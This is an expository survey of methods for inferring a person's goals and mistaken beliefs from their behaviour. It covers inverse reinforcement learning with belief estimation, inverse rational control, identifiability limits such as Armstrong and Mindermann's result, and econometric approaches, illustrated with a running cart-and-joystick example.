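A learner can sometimes correct a person's mistakes without finding out what the person believes. A reviewer of Reddy and colleagues' paper suggested working out the best actions under the real dynamics and recording which actions the person takes instead. *Improving Robot-Centric Learning from Demonstration via Personalized Embeddings* (Schrum, Hedlund and Gombolay, 2021) applies a similar idea, called MIND MELD, to people who teach robots.

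MIND MELD builds on DAgger, a method in which the robot attempts a task and a person supplies the action it should have taken. People often give poor corrections, especially in real time, so MIND MELD learns to predict the right corrections from the poor ones. It summarises each teacher's habits in a short list of numbers, called an embedding, and uses this to adjust its predictions. For example, the same correction should lead to a sharper turn if it comes from a teacher who steers too little than from one who steers too much.

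To learn the conversion, the system needs examples where the right correction is known, so it depends on known-goal tasks as much as the belief-based methods do. It doesn't have to determine whether a teacher steers too little because they misjudge the car or react slowly. But these causes may have different effects in a new vehicle or at a different speed, so a conversion learned from the old corrections may no longer apply.

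### Beliefs that change with practice

A measurement of someone's beliefs can go out of date. Suppose the cart driver wants to stop at 3 and, after each attempt, moves their estimate of the joystick's strength halfway towards the truth. A calibrated learner measured the driver's estimate before the first attempt and never updates that measurement, while an uncalibrated learner assumes the driver knows the joystick's true strength.

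| Attempt | Push | Cart lands at | Goal inferred by the calibrated learner | Goal inferred by the uncalibrated learner |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 3 | 6 | 3 | 6 |
| 2 | 2 | 4 | 2 | 4 |
| 3 | 1.71 | 3.43 | 1.71 | 3.43 |
| 4 | 1.6 | 3.2 | 1.6 | 3.2 |

The calibrated learner is exactly right at first. From the third attempt on, it does worse than the learner that made no allowance for false beliefs, because it still corrects for an error that the driver has nearly stopped making.

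Tian, Tomizuka and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Modeling and Influencing the Dynamics of Human Learning*, estimate how a person's beliefs change instead of assuming that they are fixed. If θ_t is what the person believes at time t, their next belief depends on their initial belief and on everything they have seen and done since:

$$\theta_{t+1}=f(\theta_0,\;x_{0:t+1},\;u_{0:t})$$

Here x stands for the states and u for the person's actions. The learner finds the θ_0 and f that make the recorded actions most probable, assuming the person chooses each action by the softmax rule using their beliefs at that moment. A neural network represents f, so the researchers don't have to decide in advance whether people learn gradually, ignore small surprises, or do something else. To keep the calculation manageable, the researchers approximate the dynamics as linear and the reward as quadratic, which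 gives a formula for the person's policy at every step.

The same equations can also describe someone whose goal changes. When the goal is known and fixed, the learner can attribute changes in behaviour to changing beliefs. If the goal is unknown or can change, a driver who starts to push less might have learned about the joystick or decided to stop sooner.

Tian and colleagues tested the method on simulated people learning to control a lander and a robot arm with a faulty motor. As the model got better at predicting their actions, it also got better at predicting their beliefs, which it had never observed. The robot then used the model to teach the simulated people by blending its commands with theirs. They learned the real dynamics much faster than they did on their own. In most cases the robot stopped intervening once their beliefs were accurate. The exception was a simulated person controlling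 the robot arm who ignored small surprises and so never quite finished learning.

This kind of help is very different from the assistance in the Lunar Lander study, which made the game respond as players expected. That assistance gives someone with a false belief less reason to correct it. The teaching robot instead exaggerated its unfamiliar behaviour at first so that real users would notice it.

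Those users moved a robot arm around four points on a table by pointing a finger at a webcam. The researchers had altered the arm to drift in one direction. They fitted the learning model to data from 12 people and tested the teaching on another ten, each of whom used one altered arm with teaching and another without. Participants' commands were closer to optimal when the robot taught them (F(1,19) = 12.943, p = 0.001). There was weaker evidence that the benefit differed between the first and second halves of a session (p = 0.098), so it is less clear that teaching made people improve faster.

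Tian and colleagues used the quality of participants' commands as a proxy for their beliefs, which were not measured directly. Commands can improve because participants understand the arm's drift or because they have become more comfortable with the webcam. A practice round before each condition should have reduced the second effect. Removing the drift without warning would be a useful test, because participants who had learned to expect it should then miss in the opposite direction.

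## Mistaken beliefs: estimating them when the goal is also unknown

Without a task whose goal is known, a learner has to infer both what a person wants and what they believe from the same actions. The learner can't identify both from a single push of the joystick, but it can from pushes at several starting positions if the goal and the belief are simple enough.

Suppose the cart driver wants to reach 3 and still thinks the cart moves only as far as they push it, when it really moves twice as far. They push 3 from position 0 and 1 from position 2. These pushes take the cart to 6 and 4, so no single goal makes both correct for a driver who understands the joystick. But if choice precision is 1, they are only weak evidence of the false belief, because a driver who understands the joystick and wants 5 would make each push about half the time. The two pushes favour the false belief by only about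 1.3 to 1 over the best whole-number goal for a driver with the correct belief. A third push, of 6 from position −3, raises the ratio to about 80,000 to 1.

The inference depends on the driver caring only about where the cart stops. Suppose another driver understands the joystick, wants to stop near 3, and also enjoys pushing hard. If their reward is a² − ½(x − 3)², where a is the push and x is where the cart stops, they have the same probability of making each push as the mistaken driver, from every starting position. Observing more pushes would never distinguish the two drivers, so a learner that estimates goals and beliefs together has to restrict which goals or beliefs it considers possible.

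### Learning from a detour

Herman, Gindele and colleagues (2016), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Simultaneous Estimation of Rewards and Dynamics*, describe a demonstration with three sets of unknown numbers. The reward weights θ_R say what the person wants, θ_A describes how they believe the environment responds, and θ_T describes how it really responds. Leaving out the starting state, the probability of a set of demonstrations D is

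$$P(D\mid\theta)=\prod_{(s,a,s')\in D}\pi_{\theta_R,\theta_A}(a\mid s)\;T_{\theta_T}(s'\mid s,a)$$

The factor π is the probability of the person's choice, which depends on what they want and believe. The factor T is the probability of what happened next, which depends only on the real dynamics.

The learner starts with a guess and improves it by calculating how a small change in each number would affect the probability of the demonstrations. For any number θ_i that influences the choices, the softmax rule gives

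$$\frac{\partial\log\pi(a\mid s)}{\partial\theta_i}=\frac{\partial Q(s,a)}{\partial\theta_i}-\sum_{a'}\pi(a'\mid s)\,\frac{\partial Q(s,a')}{\partial\theta_i}$$

A change therefore helps if it raises the value of the action the person took by more than it raises the average value of the actions they might have taken. Changing a reward weight alters the value of the steps the person expects to follow. Changing a belief makes them expect to reach better or worse states. Both effects carry over into later steps, so the learner first solves the soft Bellman equations for Q and then a similar set for the derivatives. Herman and colleagues prove that repeatedly updating the derivatives converges to a single answer.

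Their aim was to learn from few demonstrations. Experts visit only the parts of an environment that suit them, so the learner has no record of how the rest behaves. If every expert walks around a forest, the learner never sees anyone struggle through it, but it can infer from the detour that the forest is probably hard to cross.

The researchers tested this on a map made from a satellite image. Their simulated traveller preferred roads, and moved in the intended direction 80% of the time on open ground and 30% in forest. The learner had to estimate the reward weights and 45 numbers describing how the traveller moved. It needed far fewer demonstrations than two other IRL methods to reach good estimates, and it described the traveller's movements more accurately. Its estimates also worked better on a second map.

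In these experiments, however, the traveller knew the real dynamics, and the researchers built this into the learner by setting θ_A equal to θ_T. The experiments show that joint estimation can save data, but they don't test whether it can find a false belief.

A person's mistaken beliefs are harder to estimate when their goal is also unknown. Once their beliefs about the environment (θ_A) can differ from the truth (θ_T), the recorded outcomes are evidence only about θ_T. The learner must then infer both the beliefs and the reward from the person's choices alone. This may be why Reddy and colleagues found that joint estimation did much worse than first estimating beliefs on tasks with known goals.

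### Assuming that the person is roughly right

Wei, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *A Bayesian Approach to Robust Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, restore the link between belief and reality but make its strength adjustable. Their learner scores each combination θ of a reward and a belief by

$$P(\theta\mid D)\propto\prod_{(s,a,s')\in D}\pi_\theta(a\mid s)\;\times\prod_{(s,a,s')\in D}\hat{T}_\theta(s'\mid s,a)^{\lambda}$$

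The product of choice probabilities is the usual likelihood. The other product is the prior, which favours beliefs that would have led the person to expect what happened. This prior is unusual because it depends on the data. λ sets how accurate the learner assumes the person's beliefs to be. At λ = 0, the person might believe anything, and at high values their beliefs have to agree with the recorded outcomes.

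Without the prior, the learner can explain a frequent action by either a higher reward or a higher believed chance of a good outcome. Suppose an action leads to a state worth 10 half the time and to a state worth nothing otherwise, and the discount factor γ is 0.9. If the person takes this action more often than the learner expected, they may think the chance of reaching the better state is 90%, which would add 0.9 × 0.4 × 10 = 3.6 to the action's value. Or they may know the true odds and get an extra reward of 3.6 from the action itself.

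Wei and colleagues show that this exchange is always possible. If the learner changes the person's believed probabilities by $\Delta\hat{T}$, it can change the reward by

$$\Delta R(s,a)=-\gamma\sum_{s'}\Delta\hat{T}(s'\mid s,a)\,V(s')$$

and every choice probability stays the same. They conclude that a joint method with no such prior, like that of Herman and colleagues, can't in general recover the reward accurately.

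They illustrate the effect of λ with a simulated expert that travelled from one corner of a 25-square grid to the opposite corner. The learner received 100 demonstrations of 50 steps each and estimated how likely each square was to be the target. The baseline was a two-stage method that estimates the dynamics from the recorded moves, then holds them fixed while inferring the reward.

| Method | Estimated probability that the true target is the target |
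| --- | --- |
| Two-stage | 0.36 |
| Joint, λ = 0.001 | 0.21 |
| Joint, λ = 0.5 | 0.43 |
| Joint, λ = 10 | 0.41 |

With the weakest prior, the learner also inferred that the expert believed it could move diagonally, which the grid doesn't allow. Many of these imaginary moves led towards the target. The expert had no such belief, but the weak prior gave the learner too much freedom to attribute false beliefs to it.

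A strong prior causes the opposite problem for people who really are mistaken. When the cart driver pushes 3 and the cart lands at 6, the prior makes the landing evidence that the driver expected it. As λ increases, the learner comes closer to assuming that the driver understands the joystick and therefore wanted 6.

### Why a strong prior makes a robot cautious

Wei and colleagues were mainly interested in robots that have to learn from recordings, with no chance to practise. They found that a strong prior makes such a robot's policy more robust. When the believed dynamics fit the recorded outcomes closely, a version of the likelihood that discounts later steps reduces to approximately

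$$\ell(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{\text{expert}}\Big[\sum_t\gamma^tR(s_t,a_t)\Big]-\mathbb{E}\big[V(s_0)\big]$$

The first expectation is the reward that the expert collected in the real environment. V(s_0) is the value, from the same starting point, of the best plan available in the environment as the learner models it. (Like the soft value introduced earlier, it includes a bonus for varied behaviour.)

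The learner can increase ℓ by changing the dynamics so that plans turn out worse, which lowers V(s_0). The prior prevents this in situations the experts' data cover, but the learned model can be arbitrarily pessimistic everywhere else. A robot that plans with this model therefore avoids unfamiliar situations. Earlier methods achieved similar caution through penalties that researchers had to design by hand.

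The researchers tested two algorithms in MuJoCo, a physics simulator, using three simulated robots and three sets of background recordings for each. BM-IRL solves the joint problem directly, while RM-IRL uses the approximation above. Both had ten expert demonstrations and a strong accuracy prior. They outperformed the other methods in six of the nine settings and came very close to the best in two more. Another method, ML-IRL, did clearly better in the remaining setting, probably because the recordings covered so little of the experts' behaviour that planning for the worst made the robot too cautious. BM-IRL beat RM-IRL in seven of the nine settings, but its training was less stable.

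These scores measure how well the robots moved, but they don't test whether the method can recover a human's false beliefs, since the experts were trained programs and no human took part. The pessimistic dynamics are also a poor estimate of anyone's beliefs, because the learner chose them where it had no evidence.

The two aims can conflict. Wei and colleagues prove a bound on how much worse the robot could perform than the expert, and the bound loosens as the estimated dynamics depart from the real ones. The multiplier on this error grows with the square of 1/(1 − γ), which is 10,000 when γ is 0.99. A learner that correctly inferred the driver's mistaken belief about the joystick would therefore get a worse guarantee if it used that belief to plan its own movements. It should use the driver's belief to infer the reward and the real dynamics to plan. Wei and colleagues leave the choice of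 a suitable prior for biased human demonstrators to future work.

### The right behaviour for the wrong task

Some neuroscientists want to infer an animal's beliefs so that they can look for them in its brain. Their approach, inverse rational control, assumes that the animal makes the best choices for the task it thinks it faces. If the real task is different, the animal is rational but not optimal.

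Wu, Schrater and Pitkow (2018), in *Inverse Rational Control*, applied this to a simulated forager that moves between two boxes. Food appears and disappears in each box, and a coloured light gives an unreliable indication of whether any is there. The forager has fixed assumptions, for example about how quickly food comes back. It also has a running estimate of whether each box contains food right now. After each action a and observation o, it updates this estimate by Bayes' rule:

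$$b'(s')\propto O(o\mid s')\sum_s\hat{T}(s'\mid s,a)\,b(s)$$

Here b(s) is the probability the forager assigns to state s, and O(o|s′) is the probability it assigns to observing o in state s′. The forager then chooses an action by the softmax rule, using its running estimate in place of the state.

The learner can't see the forager's running estimate, so the learner begins with a guess about the forager's assumptions and costs and uses it to work out what the forager probably believed at each moment. It then adjusts the guess to make the forager's actions more probable and repeats both steps until the guess settles.

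The researchers gave their forager wrong assumptions about both boxes:

| Chance per time step | Box 1, real | Box 1, assumed | Box 2, real | Box 2, assumed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Food appears | 0.15 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.15 |
| Food disappears | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.04 | 0.08 |

After emptying box 1, this forager expects to wait five steps on average for more food, but the real average is nearly seven, so it has a reason to come back too soon. A learner that assumed the forager knew the real rates might attribute its early returns to a small penalty for travelling or for pressing the button that opens the box.

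From 5,000 time steps of behaviour, the method recovered values close to the true ones for both the assumptions and the costs. A new forager with the recovered values divided its time between the locations in similar proportions to the original and waited about as long between presses.

The direct comparison with the true values is better evidence that the estimates are right than similar behaviour alone. Wu and colleagues point out that a higher cost of pressing can compensate for optimism about the food, so a learner could overestimate both and still predict the right number of presses. The direct comparison is possible only because the forager was simulated.

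Wu, Kwon and colleagues (2020), in *Rational thoughts in neural codes*, later extended the approach to neural activity, again with simulated agents.

### Catching fireflies

The foraging method requires a short list of possible actions, and it assumes that the learner can see everything the forager sees. Kwon, Schrater and colleagues (2020) removed both restrictions in *Inverse Rational Control with Partially Observable Continuous Nonlinear Dynamics*. They tested their method on a simulated task much like the one Stavropoulos and colleagues gave their participants, with a briefly visible target called a "firefly". The agent can estimate its speed from the flow of the ground, but it has no landmarks.

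Because solving such a task from scratch for every guess about the agent would take too long, Kwon and colleagues train one neural network to perform it under many different assumptions and rewards. Each practice episode uses a different combination, which the network receives as input. After training, it can produce good behaviour for any combination in the range it practised on. The learner then searches for the combination that makes the observed agent's actions most probable, averaging over 50 samples of what the agent might have sensed at each moment.

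The recovered values closely matched the true ones after 500 fireflies, a realistic number because animals in these experiments do hundreds of trials. With fewer fireflies, the best-fitting values were less accurate.

Daptardar, Schrater and Pitkow (2019), in an earlier paper with the same title, included a simpler version in one dimension. There, the agent updates its estimate μ of its own position after each action a by

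$$\mu_{t+1}=\mu_t+g\,a_t$$

The number g is how far the agent thinks each unit of action moves it, which is what the cart driver gets wrong. The learner estimated g together with the agent's uncertainty about its movements, and the true values were nearly always within the 95% confidence intervals.

Daptardar and colleagues say that inferring both rewards and dynamics is ill-posed in general. They therefore assume that the agent knows how the task is structured and is wrong only about a few numbers. All their simulated agents met this assumption, because the researchers generated them from the same family of models that the learner searched. A real animal may not belong to any such family, and the researchers acknowledge that a model can fit an animal's behaviour and still be the wrong kind.

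Chen (2022), in *Rationalizing How Monkeys Catch Fireflies*, reports the first use of inverse rational control on experimental data. The monkeys steered towards fireflies with a joystick, and the fitted model reproduced their behaviour. It implied that a monkey changes how much it relies on its senses when the joystick behaves unexpectedly, and that the monkey values targets straight ahead more than targets to the side.

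There are no true values to check these findings against. A monkey that avoids side targets may value them less, or it may wrongly expect to miss them because it misjudges how the joystick turns. The model allows both explanations, so the conclusion depends on how well the data distinguish them. Golub and colleagues faced less of this ambiguity in their cursor study because they assumed that their monkeys always aimed at the displayed target.

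### Falling short of the target

The same ambiguity arises in single movements. Suppose someone slides a puck towards targets at various distances and on average sends it only 80% of the way. They may expect targets to be close, and so judge each one to be nearer than it looks. Or they may judge the distance correctly but dislike the effort.

In *Inverse decision-making using neural amortized Bayesian actors*, Straub, Niehues and colleagues (2024) estimate these expectations and costs together, along with how imprecisely the person sees and moves. Like Kwon and colleagues, they train a neural network in advance. Theirs gives the best action for any combination of expectations, costs and noise. Training takes about ten minutes, after which the learner can sample 20,000 plausible explanations for 60 trials in about ten seconds.

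The whole range is useful because a single best estimate would hide the ambiguity. If the samples run from "expects close targets, doesn't mind effort" to "expects nothing in particular, dislikes effort", the researcher knows that the data are consistent with both explanations. Straub and colleagues use their method to study this conflict between expectations and costs. They also applied it to human data from three tasks and found that the inferred costs could explain individual participants' patterns of error.

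In the puck example, making the targets harder to see could help distinguish the effect of the person's beliefs from a dislike of effort. Suppose the person expects targets to be at distance 0, give or take 2 units, and can see them to within 1 unit. If they follow Bayes' rule, they will aim 80% of the way to the target. If blurring the targets raises the visual error to 2 units, they should aim only 50% of the way. Someone who aims short only because they dislike effort would, on average, still aim 80% of the way.

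*Putting perception into action with inverse optimal control for continuous psychophysics* extends this kind of analysis to people following a moving target with a computer mouse. It jointly estimates how much weight the participant gives to avoiding effort and how their internal model of the target's motion differs from its actual motion.

### Inferences that people make about each other

When nobody knows a person's true beliefs, researchers can at least check whether a method's inferences from behaviour match other people's. Owain Evans, Andreas Stuhlmüller and Noah Goodman did this in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (2016). Their method uses Bayes' rule to infer preferences, beliefs and biases together, allowing for false beliefs and for people giving in to temptations they had planned to resist. For example, someone who walks past a good noodle shop might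 dislike noodles or might not know the shop is there.

The researchers showed human participants the same choices and asked them to explain the choices and infer the preferences behind them. Like the model, the participants often attributed choices to systematic errors, and they seemed to allow for those errors when judging what someone wanted. This supports the model as an account of how people interpret each other, but it is weaker evidence that the inferences are correct, since people also misread each other.

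Ze Gong and Yu Zhang studied false beliefs about a robot in *What Is It You Really Want of Me?* (2020). Their method learns from ratings instead of demonstrations. A person watches a robot and scores its behaviour. A low score could mean the person dislikes what the robot did or misunderstands what it can do, so the method estimates the person's preferences and their beliefs about the robot together. They tested it in simulation and with people whose beliefs were biased by the robot's appearance. They report that it recovered preferences that a method assuming correct beliefs could get completely wrong.

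### What each method would infer about the cart driver

The methods differ mainly in how they limit the possible explanations. The table applies them to the driver who pushes 3 from position 0, 1 from position 2 and 6 from position −3. In this comparison, the learner already knows that the driver cares only about where the cart stops.

| Approach | What it assumes about beliefs | Inferred goal |
| --- | --- | --- |
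| Herman and colleagues, as tested | They match the real dynamics | About 6 |
| Wei and colleagues, strong prior | They fit the recorded outcomes | About 6 |
| Wei and colleagues, weak prior | Almost nothing | No unique answer |
| Inverse rational control | They have a known form with a few unknown numbers | 3, if the only unknown is how far each unit of push moves the cart |
| Reddy and colleagues | They are the same as on known-goal tasks | 3 |

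The weak prior gives no unique answer because the learner can pair any goal with a belief that explains the driver's pushes. A driver who wants 6 would make the same pushes if they thought the cart always moved 3 further than they pushed it. Inverse rational control avoids this only by leaving such beliefs out of its model. If the driver held one, the method would confidently infer the wrong goal.

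Changing the joystick can provide evidence that isn't available from more pushes on the old one. Suppose an engineer makes the cart move exactly as far as the push and tells the driver. The mistaken driver, who thought it worked that way all along, will still push 3 from position 0. The driver who understood the old joystick and enjoys pushing hard will now push 6, the hardest push available.

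## When skill and goal cannot be told apart

A learner that could watch someone forever would learn their policy exactly, meaning the probability of every action in every state, but it might still not know their goal. A quantity is identifiable if unlimited data of a given kind would determine its value. A person's goal often isn't identifiable, even when the learner knows precisely how they choose.

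### Rewards that lead to the same choices

Suppose someone takes a lift from the lobby to their office on the fifth floor and gets a reward of 10 for arriving. Suppose they also gain 1 for every floor they go up and lose 1 for every floor they go down. Any trip that ends at the office gains 5 from these extra rewards, whatever detours it includes, so they don't change which trip is best.

Potential shaping adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for every step from s to s′, where Φ assigns an arbitrary number to each state. In the soft Bellman equations, this lowers the value of every action in state s by the same amount, Φ(s). Softmax choices depend only on the differences between these values, so the policy stays the same.

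The extra rewards are harmless as long as they depend on which floors the lift passes. But many methods attach rewards to actions, and would give +1 for pressing "up" and −1 for pressing "down". Suppose a technician rewires the lift so that "down" moves it two floors. A machine with this reward could then gain a point each time it pressed "up" twice and "down" once, and repeat this indefinitely without reaching the office, because the lift would always return to where it started.

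Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026), in *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, name one other source of ambiguity for a learner that knows how the person chooses. If the person can't reach a state, the learner can't tell from their behaviour how much they would like it.

An observer also can't infer the scale of the reward from choices alone, because doubling every reward and halving the choice precision β leaves the choice probabilities unchanged. Suppose Ann picks the better of two options 95% of the time and Bob picks it 73% of the time. Under the softmax rule, the log odds of picking the better option equal β times the difference in value between the options, which is about 3 for Ann and 1 for Bob. Ann's β could be three times Bob's, or the difference in value could be three times as large for her.

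*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) calls this ambiguity unproblematic, because rescaling a reward doesn't change which outcomes the person prefers. That seems right for a machine that helps only Ann. But a machine with one hour to give to either Ann or Bob would need to know which of them cares more, and it can't learn that from their choices.

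### Solving the joystick example

The cart driver's pushes depend on three unknown numbers: the goal G, the distance g that the driver thinks the cart moves per unit of push, and any constant distance c that they think it moves on top of that. A driver who aims accurately from position x will push

$$a=\frac{G-c-x}{g}$$

If c is zero, a push of 3 from position 0 fixes only the ratio of G to g. The driver may want to reach 3 and think the cart moves as far as the push, or want 6 and think it moves twice as far, or want 1.5 and think it moves half as far. More evidence narrows this down:

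| Evidence | What the learner can work out |
| --- | --- |
| One push of 3 from position 0 | G − c = 3g |
| Many pushes from position 0 that average 3 | The same, plus how much the pushes vary |
| Pushes that average 3 from position 0 and 1 from position 2 | g = 1 and G − c = 3 |
| These, plus a push of 4 from position 0 when asked to stop at 4 | g = 1, c = 0 and G = 3 |

Repetition makes the average more precise but can't reveal a constant bias such as c. That takes a trial with a known goal.

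Repetition does reveal the spread of the pushes, but this has two possible causes. If the driver can make a push of any size and the reward is minus the squared distance from the goal, softmax choices follow a bell curve with variance 1/(2βg²). Execution noise adds σ², and the learner sees only the total. With g at 1, a spread of 0.71 could come from a steady hand and a β of 1, or from perfect choices and a shaky hand. Doubling the penalty for missing would help, because it would reduce the careless driver's spread to 0.5 and leave the shaky driver's at 0.71. (This assumes that higher stakes don't affect the driver's hand.)

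The trial with a known goal also depends on the assumption that the driver's belief carries over to the new task. Suppose the learner tests the driver with an empty cart, and the driver then works with a loaded one that they expect to move half as far per push. If the driver pushes 3, they want to reach 1.5, but the learner will conclude that they want to reach 3.

### Counting the unknowns

The cart is an easy case because a formula with three numbers covers every push. A task with 10 states and 4 actions is harder if no formula connects them. The four action probabilities in each state add up to 1, so only three are free. For each state and action, the person's beliefs consist of ten probabilities for the next state, nine of which are free.

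| | Free numbers |
| --- | --- |
| Policy (what unlimited data reveal) | 10 × 3 = 30 |
| Reward for each state and action | 10 × 4 = 40 |
| Believed dynamics | 10 × 4 × 9 = 360 |

Even if the learner knows the person's beliefs and β, it has 30 numbers from which to work out 40. Rearranging the soft Bellman equations shows where the other ten come from. For any policy that gives every action some chance, the rewards that produce it are

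$$R(s,a)=\frac{1}{\beta}\log\pi(a\mid s)+V(s)-\gamma\sum_{s'}\hat{T}(s'\mid s,a)\,V(s')$$

and the learner may choose V(s) freely in each of the ten states. Haoyang Cao, Samuel Cohen and Lukasz Szpruch give this characterisation in *Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2021). Moving from one choice of V to another is potential shaping again.

If the beliefs are unknown too, the learner must work out 400 numbers from 30. Setting V to zero everywhere gives an especially awkward solution, because the beliefs then drop out of the formula and the resulting reward fits the policy whatever the person believes. That reward is the logarithm of the policy, divided by β. It describes a person who likes each action for its own sake, by just enough to explain how often they take it.

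### Any goal can fit any behaviour

So far the learner has known that the person follows the softmax rule. Armstrong and Mindermann drop that assumption. They describe a person by a reward R and a planner p, which is any rule that turns a reward into a policy. The planner covers everything between wanting something and acting on it, including false beliefs, biases and carelessness. Their learner knows the environment and the person's policy π perfectly, and looks for pairs (p, R) where p(R) = π.

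The first theorem in "Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents" is that any reward fits any policy. The proof is one line long, since for every policy there is a planner that produces it whatever the reward. The paper then applies an earlier result by Tom Everitt and colleagues, which implies that whatever a machine does for someone whose reward it doesn't know, there is a possible reward under which its loss is at least half the maximum.

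Many theories fit any set of data, and scientists usually deal with this by preferring simple ones. Armstrong and Mindermann's main argument is that simplicity doesn't help here. They measure it by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that outputs a description of something. The argument has four steps:

1. Running a planner on a reward gives the policy. So a program that describes a pair needs only a short addition to describe the policy, and no pair can be much simpler than the policy itself.
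2. A few short instructions turn the policy into certain absurd pairs. In one, the person wants nothing and follows the policy anyway. In another, they get 1 for doing what they do and 0 for anything else, and always take the most rewarding action. These pairs are therefore about as simple as any pair can be.
3. Putting a minus sign on both the reward and the planner gives another pair that fits. The person now wants the opposite and always acts against it. This pair is about as simple as the original.
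4. A pair that matches human judgment about which actions are mistakes must contain more information than the policy does, so it is more complex than the absurd pairs.

Applied to a cart driver who pushes 3 from position 0, the possible explanations include these:

| What the driver wants | How the driver turns this into a push |
| --- | --- |
| To stop at 3 | Chooses the best push, but thinks the cart moves only as far as the push |
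| To stop at 6 | Chooses the best push and understands the joystick |
| Nothing | Pushes 3 whatever the goal |
| To push 3 | Chooses the most rewarding push |
| To avoid pushing 3 | Chooses the least rewarding push |
| To stop as far from 3 as possible | Chooses the worst push, and thinks the cart moves only as far as the push |

Armstrong and Mindermann offer the fourth step as a conjecture and support it with evidence that human irrationality is complicated. In one experiment, people's willingness to pay for goods depended on the last digits of their social security numbers. A full account of this bias would have to include how strong it is for each person and product, and why it is stronger for chocolate than for wine. People also disagree about what counts as a mistake. American and Indian participants explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways, and some participants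 in a study of a famous decision puzzle changed their minds about which answer was rational after hearing an argument for one. Requiring a pair to fit human judgment therefore means specifying whose judgment.

The conjecture is plausible, but the case against simplicity requires only the pair with both signs reversed. That pair predicts exactly the same behaviour as the true pair, so no observation can change the odds between them, and a machine that acted on the reversed pair would always work against the person.

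### Objections and replies

The length of a program depends on the programming language. Armstrong and Mindermann accept that their result is false in some languages, because someone could design a language that describes the right pair with a single character. They therefore restrict the result to languages that can briefly express a few basic operations, such as reversing a sign or finding the largest number in a list, as common programming languages can. But nobody has settled what makes a language reasonable in general, and "about as simple" still allows small differences in length. A standard simplicity prior halves a hypothesis's probability for every extra bit in its program, so a pair that is ten bits longer starts out about 1,000 times less likely. This prior could favour the true pair over its reversal, but only because of an arbitrary choice in how the language represents minus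 signs.

The theorem allows implausible planners, such as people who ignore their goals entirely or reliably do the opposite of what they want. Excluding them removes only some of the competing explanations. If the learner considers only people who follow the softmax rule with a positive β, the drivers who want to avoid what they do disappear from the table. The driver who simply likes pushing 3 remains, since nothing about that driver is irrational. To exclude that driver, the learner also has to restrict the reward, for example by assuming that drivers care only about where the cart stops.

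Armstrong and Mindermann would agree with these restrictions, which they call normative assumptions. The objection is correct that sensible restrictions are easy to name, but the theorem shows that a learner can't get them from behaviour. In practice, a learner's conclusions about someone's goal are only as good as what its designers assumed about mistakes.

People often agree when they infer each other's goals. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions that they didn't learn from observation alone. Another possible source of assumptions is evolution. Apparent biases may have been good uses of limited brainpower in the environments where humans evolved, so the learner could treat people as rational for those environments. Armstrong and Mindermann think this would be extremely hard to carry out. It would also require human goals to match evolution's "goals", and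 the two differ.

### Options with a known value

Economists have studied a narrower version of the problem, in which people choose by something like the softmax rule but may have false beliefs. As Rawat and Rust note, economists usually want to predict how people would respond to a new policy, and confusing tastes with beliefs can ruin the prediction. In much of this work, economists try to recover both tastes and beliefs while assuming as little as possible.

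Researchers often assume they know the reward for a particular action. In the example with 10 states and 4 actions, suppose doing nothing brings a reward of zero in every state. That leaves 30 unknown rewards to match the 30 numbers in the policy, and a learner that is also given the person's beliefs and β can solve for all of them. Reddy and colleagues use tasks with known goals, where every reward is given and only the beliefs must be found.

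The drawback is that doing nothing might not be worth the same in every situation. An evening at home is less pleasant for someone who can't pay the heating bill than for someone who can. If the learner assumes both evenings are worth zero, it will attribute the difference in value to the other actions, and may then predict badly what people would do under a new policy.

### What a deadline reveals

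An, Hu and Xiao (2018), in *Dynamic Decisions under Subjective Expectations*, recover beliefs and payoffs together from how choices change as a deadline approaches. They assume that a person's beliefs and payoffs stay constant, but the person still behaves differently near the deadline because there is less future to plan for.

Suppose a woman decides each year whether to work, and her household income is either low or high. Staying home is worth 0, β is 1, and there is no discounting. In her last year before retirement, she works with probability 27% if income is low and 73% if it is high. With no future to consider, her choices depend only on that year's payoffs, so under the softmax rule working is worth −1 at low income and +1 at high income. The soft value of entering that year is then 0.31 at low income and 1.31 at high income, a difference of 1.

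A year earlier, with a low income, she works with a probability of 40%, which means that working is worth only 0.4 less to her than staying home. She dislikes the work itself as much as she will next year, so the other 0.6 must come from what she expects it to lead to. She must believe that working raises her chance of a high income next year by 60 percentage points. If the researcher also knows that she expects a 10% chance if she stays home, she must expect a 70% chance if she works, and the researcher can compare this with how often women like her get a high income after working.

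An and colleagues prove that the approach can work even if the researcher never sees the last year, given enough variation in choices over time. With three income levels, the researcher needs six consecutive years of choices and must know the person's beliefs for one action at one income level. If the researcher knows the beliefs for one action at every income level, four years are enough. To support the assumption that some beliefs are accurate, An and colleagues cite a survey in which people's estimates of their own survival matched official statistics at age 68, though not at other ages.

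They applied the method to American women aged 39 to 60, using a long-running household survey. The women overestimated the chances that a low income would rise and that a high income would fall. The model predicts that if their beliefs were accurate, women with low and medium incomes would be more likely to work and women with high incomes less likely.

These findings depend heavily on payoffs staying constant for two decades. In the example, a woman would make the same choices if she expected nothing from working but disliked it by 0.4 this year and by 1 next year, perhaps because her health is getting worse. The method would report her growing dislike as a belief about income. The method also assumes that people don't learn, although people in their forties and fifties have had plenty of chances to notice how their incomes change.

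If there is no deadline, choices don't vary with time, so An and colleagues need another variable. The person must have accurate beliefs about it, and its effect on their immediate payoff must be linear. It must also take at least two more values than the variable that people may be wrong about. A published bonus for working might qualify. Suppose the bonus can be 100, 200 or 300 euros. If its effect is linear, going from 100 to 200 adds as much to the immediate payoff as going from 200 to 300. Any difference in how people's choices respond to the two increases must then come from their view of the future, which depends on their beliefs. But if the third hundred euros matters less to someone than the second, the effect isn't linear, and the researcher will mistake this for an effect of the person's beliefs.

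### Variables that matter only through beliefs

Firms often have to guess what their competitors will do. Aguirregabiria (2020), in *Identification of Firms' Beliefs in Structural Models of Market Competition*, studies how to recover these guesses from firms' decisions, and explains that this requires some restriction on either profits or beliefs. He uses an exclusion restriction, which assumes that some variable affects one firm's costs but has no direct effect on another firm's profits. If the second firm reacts to that variable, it must be because it expects the first firm to behave differently.

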